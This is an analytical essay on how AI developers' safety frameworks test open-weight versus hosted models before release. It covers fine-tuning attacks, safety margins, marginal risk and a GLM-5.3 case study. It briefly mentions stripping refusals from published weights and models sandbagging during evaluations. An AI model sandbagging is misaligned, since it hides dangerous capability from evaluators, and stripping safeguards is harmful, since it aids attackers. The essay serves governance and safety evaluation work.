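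In the current version, Anthropic recommends that a frontier developer make a strong case that attackers won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe through its products or by stealing its weights. It doesn't prescribe a method for making this case. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, the case has to cover modified weights too. A developer could hardly make that case without fine-tuning the model, so the policy implies a fine-tuning test without naming one. But these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

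Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), testers seek to apply scaffolding, computation and "other augmentations" suited to each threat, so that they assess the systems people are likely to build with the model. Fine-tuning could count as an augmentation, but the passage doesn't name it or distinguish hosted models from those with published weights.

This omission matters because Google considers a model acceptable for further development and deployment if it has reached none of the framework's capability levels. Taken literally, this rule could allow Google to publish a model's weights based on tests suited to a hosted model. For a model that has reached one of the levels, Google can accept weaker security for the weights if it judges that the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks.

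Google's rule for reassessment is also poorly suited to changes in access, because it applies to later versions of a model that have meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance. Eleven weeks after releasing Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google let customers fine-tune it, but that alone did not make it a new version. OpenAI's rule would clearly cover such a case.

Meta says that its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* applies the same standards to its frontier models whether it releases them openly, through a controlled API or in closed form. The same standards can still lead to different tests. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* describes a subset of evaluations chosen for a model that Meta would offer only in its own products, without external tools. This subset is reasonable for that level of access, but Meta would need to run the remaining evaluations before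 letting outside developers connect the model to their own tools.

The European Union's code of practice asks companies to test a model with the same elicitation abilities as the misuse actors in each risk scenario, and with the tools and scaffolds of the model's expected use. It names fine-tuning as one possible elicitation technique. Anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it, so a company that follows the code should test a fine-tuned version before publishing the weights, at least if its scenarios include an attacker with the necessary skill.

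The code may also apply to companies that modify someone else's model. Tse and colleagues explain that such a company becomes the model's provider once its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This could cover METR's example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss and publishes the result. The original developer can't test a model the start-up hasn't built yet, so it makes sense for the start-up to be responsible for testing it.

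A detailed policy that named today's best fine-tuning method would soon be out of date, but outsiders can't easily check whether a company has kept a general promise to "match adversaries". OpenAI's sentence is a good compromise because it states a principle that should last and gives an example specific enough for outsiders to check.

### Different rules for open and closed models

Tse and colleagues' framework for Concordia AI and Z.AI has the most explicit rule on how release mode should affect the assessment. Developers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it by fine-tuning. They can judge a closed model as the provider intends to run it, with its standing instructions, refusal training and monitoring in place.

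Besides capability, the framework covers the environment in which people will use the model, who might cause harm with it, and how well society could withstand that harm. A release is unacceptable if the danger from the model, its users and its environment exceeds what society can withstand. Weights that are too dangerous to publish one year could therefore be acceptable two years later if hospitals and software companies had improved their defences. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor, so two careful developers could disagree about the same model.

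The developer then places the release in one of three zones:

| Zone | Result of the assessment | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions. | Publish the weights, with documentation and continued monitoring of their impact. |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and the platforms that host the model take further measures. | Release in stages, limit access to vetted users or particular purposes, or offer an API while deciding about the weights. |
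| Red | The model crosses a "red line", an outcome the framework treats as unacceptable. | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again. |

To put a model in the green zone, a developer must test altered versions as well as the version it plans to publish, because the zone's definition includes altered versions. The tampering tests described earlier are therefore a condition of full release.

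The yellow zone is harder to apply to open-weight models than to closed ones. Identity checks, filters and monitoring stop working on downloaded copies, so a yellow rating is mainly a reason to delay publication or choose another kind of release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also argues that policy should move past a choice between open and closed. But intermediate options reduce the risk only while they last. If a developer publishes the weights after six months of vetted access, those months help only if defenders have used them to prepare or the developer has learned something that could change its decision.

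If a developer moves a published model into the red zone, it can no longer suspend the release. Hosting platforms can remove copies and defenders can prepare for attacks, but the developer can do little.

The framework calls for retesting when the release mode changes, and also when there are material changes in a model's training data, later training methods, architecture, tools or agent abilities. When a model moves from an API to published weights, the untampered model's score on a set of questions should stay roughly the same. But the developer needs new results from fine-tuning and other tampering, and it can no longer rely on evidence about filters and account bans.

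### Whether "as deployed" is too lenient

Judging a closed model as deployed assumes it will stay closed. A developer that knew only that the invented model scored 10 as served wouldn't know how much it was relying on the model's safeguards or how much it could lose if the model were stolen.

Tse and colleagues partly recognise the problem. They note that higher thresholds for closed models assume effective internal governance, and that customers can use fine-tuning services to override a hosted model's safeguards. Still, their rule doesn't require a developer to find out what would happen if the safeguards failed.

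Developers have good reason to count safeguards, because safeguards affect how much harm a release is likely to cause. If developers ignored them, they would have to withhold every closed model with a dangerous ability, however well they controlled its use. The disagreement is therefore about when to count safeguards.

OpenAI first measures a model's capability using a version that almost never refuses, then considers safeguards in a second step. If the model crosses a threshold, OpenAI writes a separate report that lists the ways users could cause severe harm, matches each one to particular safeguards and gives evidence that those safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose different conditions. This seems better than relying on a single score for the model as deployed, because the people deciding can see how dangerous the model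 would be if a safeguard failed.

Theft is a harder problem because the developer can't fix it afterwards. In 2025, Anthropic gave one reason to worry less about it when it excluded sophisticated insiders from one of its security standards. The biological threat it was considering required many people to have access to an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak (one that works on almost any request) was more likely than theft to give them that access. That judgment is plausible only if the thief keeps the weights private.

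The rule for closed models should therefore make an exception for theft. A developer with excellent security might still release a model that a thief could push over the threshold, but it would have to explicitly justify relying on that security.

### How far below the threshold is far enough

A score just below a threshold is weak grounds for release, because an attacker may do better than the testers did. Let τ be the threshold and Ê the best score the testers reached. A developer that relies on the model's lack of ability should require:

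Ê + *u* + *f* + *n* < τ

Here *u* allows for attackers who are already better at elicitation than the testers, *f* for methods that people will discover later, and *n* for measurement error. Google acknowledges the need for something like *u* when it notes that other actors may put much more effort into eliciting capabilities than it does into assessing risk. If a model might be sandbagging, *u* should be larger. OpenAI's framework suggests either using a method that overcomes sandbagging or assuming a conservative upper bound.

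Release mode affects *f* most. Google sets "alert thresholds" below its capability levels to flag a model that might reach a level before the next full assessment. If new methods raise a model's score by *g* points a year and the next assessment is *t* years away, the developer needs a margin of *f* = *gt*. For a model behind an API, *t* is the time until the next test. For published weights, which the developer can't recall after a bad result, *t* is how long the model remains useful to attackers.

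Suppose that new methods add 8 points a year and that *u* and *n* are zero. A developer that retests its API model every six months needs a margin of 4 points, so it could accept any score below 56. If attackers would find the published weights useful for three years, the margin is 24 points and the score after unrestricted fine-tuning has to be below 36. A model that scored 50 would be below the threshold on the day of publication but reach it 15 months later.

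The calculation is simple, but nobody can estimate *g* well. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale between a model that passed its tests and one that would be dangerous. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that, in the policy's first year, it had not designed the tests in one area to establish that buffer and could not predict the buffer with confidence using its techniques. Some tests also left out basic elicitation methods, such as keeping the best of several answers, though Anthropic thought the risk of seriously underestimating the model was low.

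Even an accurately measured sixfold buffer might be too small, because attackers could use it up through better elicitation alone if their gains matched those in the research AISI cites.

When a margin is too uncertain to calculate, a developer can assume that the model has crossed the threshold unless there is good evidence that it hasn't. OpenAI reports in its governance framework that it has done this. For a hosted model, this assumption means adding some safeguards and annoying some customers. With published weights, there are few safeguards to add, so the developer may have to delay or cancel the release. That gives developers of open-weight models a strong incentive to interpret uncertain results as below the threshold, so outsiders should look most closely at their borderline cases.

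### Added risk and total risk

A model can cross a threshold without its release making the world much more dangerous. Absolute risk is the danger a model poses regardless of what else is available, and marginal risk is the danger its release adds. If attackers already have an equally good model, the marginal risk may be close to zero even though the absolute risk remains high.

Marginal risk seems the natural basis for a single developer's release decision, because withholding a model prevents only the harm that its release would have added. Google considers the abilities and safeguards of other available models when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI relied partly on the same kind of comparison for gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues also use it to set the amount of testing. They want the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continued monitoring for open-weight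 releases that surpass the best closed models. Releases that match those models would need standard evaluations, and releases well below them would need less testing.

Comparing an open-weight model with the best closed ones can be misleading. Attackers can remove the safeguards from published weights much more easily than they can get past a closed model's safeguards, so an open-weight model that is only as capable as the best closed ones can still add a great deal of risk. Testers should compare what attackers could extract from the new weights with what they could already extract from other models, including closed ones with their safeguards on.

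The argument that a release adds little risk beyond what is already available is also weaker for published weights, because dangerous help may later become harder to get elsewhere. Suppose a developer justifies publishing a model's weights partly on the grounds that a rival's API already gives dangerous help to anyone who asks. If the rival fixes its API a month later, the published weights become the easiest source of that help. If the developer had offered the model only through its own API, it could have strengthened its safeguards again.

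#### How companies limit the argument

If every developer cites its rivals' weak safeguards to justify weakening its own, all of them may end up with weak safeguards. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. But OpenAI must also find that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The last condition would be hard to meet if OpenAI published a model's weights, because users can remove most of the safeguards that come with them.

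Anthropic has moved further towards marginal risk. Its original policy committed it to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, which could make the world less safe.

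The current policy still requires Anthropic to report absolute risk. In its regular risk reports, the company must estimate the danger that remains after safeguards and disclose when a model poses a significant risk, even if Anthropic's own contribution is small. If an argument about marginal risk is a major part of a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Both requirements are useful, but the board and the trust are still judging a comparison Anthropic made between itself and its competitors.

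#### Small steps that add up

Small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even if developers judge each increase honestly. Suppose the best existing open-weight model scores 50 after unrestricted fine-tuning, the threshold is 60, and every developer considers an increase of 3 points acceptable. The next four releases could score 53, 56, 59 and 62, giving attackers a model above the threshold even though no developer added more than 3 points. Tse and colleagues warn about this effect and ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold for release.

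A baseline with a fixed date shows the drift. OpenAI's High threshold in biology uses a 2021 baseline, so it doesn't shift as newer models come out. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons similarly uses as its baseline what a team could have done with only the best AI models of 2023.

Once several models above the threshold are freely available, a fixed baseline would still lead the next developer to withhold an equally capable model, even though doing so would hardly reduce the danger. Developers should therefore report both comparisons. The comparison with current models shows how much danger one release would add, and the comparison with a fixed date shows how much all the releases since then have added together. If the first is small and the second is large, a single developer can't solve the problem by withholding its model. Solving it requires an agreement between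 developers, government limits or better defences.

### GLM-5.3

Z.AI faced these questions in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model trained specifically to find security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.AI considered the model so capable that it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety and security controls. The delay was part of the staged release described earlier, in which vetted security partners got the model first and the full weights came last.

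Z.AI reported results from two cybersecurity tests. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well models find known security flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can work out how to exploit real flaws, it trailed only those two among the models Z.AI tested. Z.AI also said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them high or critical in severity, including some in the Linux kernel.

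Neither Axios nor Tse and colleagues mention any tests of altered versions, such as a copy of GLM-5.3 without refusals or one with further training in hacking, so it is unclear whether Z.AI ran such tests. In their framework, which Z.AI staff helped to write, Tse and colleagues call worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. Z.AI acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

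Altered versions of GLM-5.3 might not have scored much higher on the cybersecurity tests. Z.AI had already trained the model heavily in cybersecurity, and OpenAI found with gpt-oss that extra practice adds little to a model that already has extensive relevant training. But the two benchmarks don't measure how much the model could help an attacker in biology, where removing refusals made the biggest difference for gpt-oss. They also don't show whether GLM-5.3 would have carried out a complete attack if someone had removed its tendency to refuse.

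The two scores are still evidence about marginal risk. Z.AI's model scored close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are both closed, so publishing it gave attackers comparable skill on these tests without filters or bans. Under Tse and colleagues' approach, a model that beats leading closed models in a dangerous area should get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit. The security partners may have provided some of that scrutiny, but without published findings, outsiders can't tell whether the partners assessed the model's dangers or mainly used it to find flaws in their own systems.

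Defenders benefited from the delay. Z.AI's partners could look for flaws before attackers had the weights, and Z.AI offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Hugging Face's use of the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in is good evidence that defenders need models like these. However, two weeks gives organisations little time to fix what they find, and software that nobody updates would remain vulnerable after publication.

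The delay also allowed only about 10 working days for testing, half of what the EU's code suggests for most evaluations, though Z.AI may have started earlier. Z.AI could still have made a version without refusals and rerun both benchmarks, since removing refusals from an open-weight model can take as little as a single command. Publishing those scores beside the original ones would have let outsiders judge the model that attackers were likely to use.
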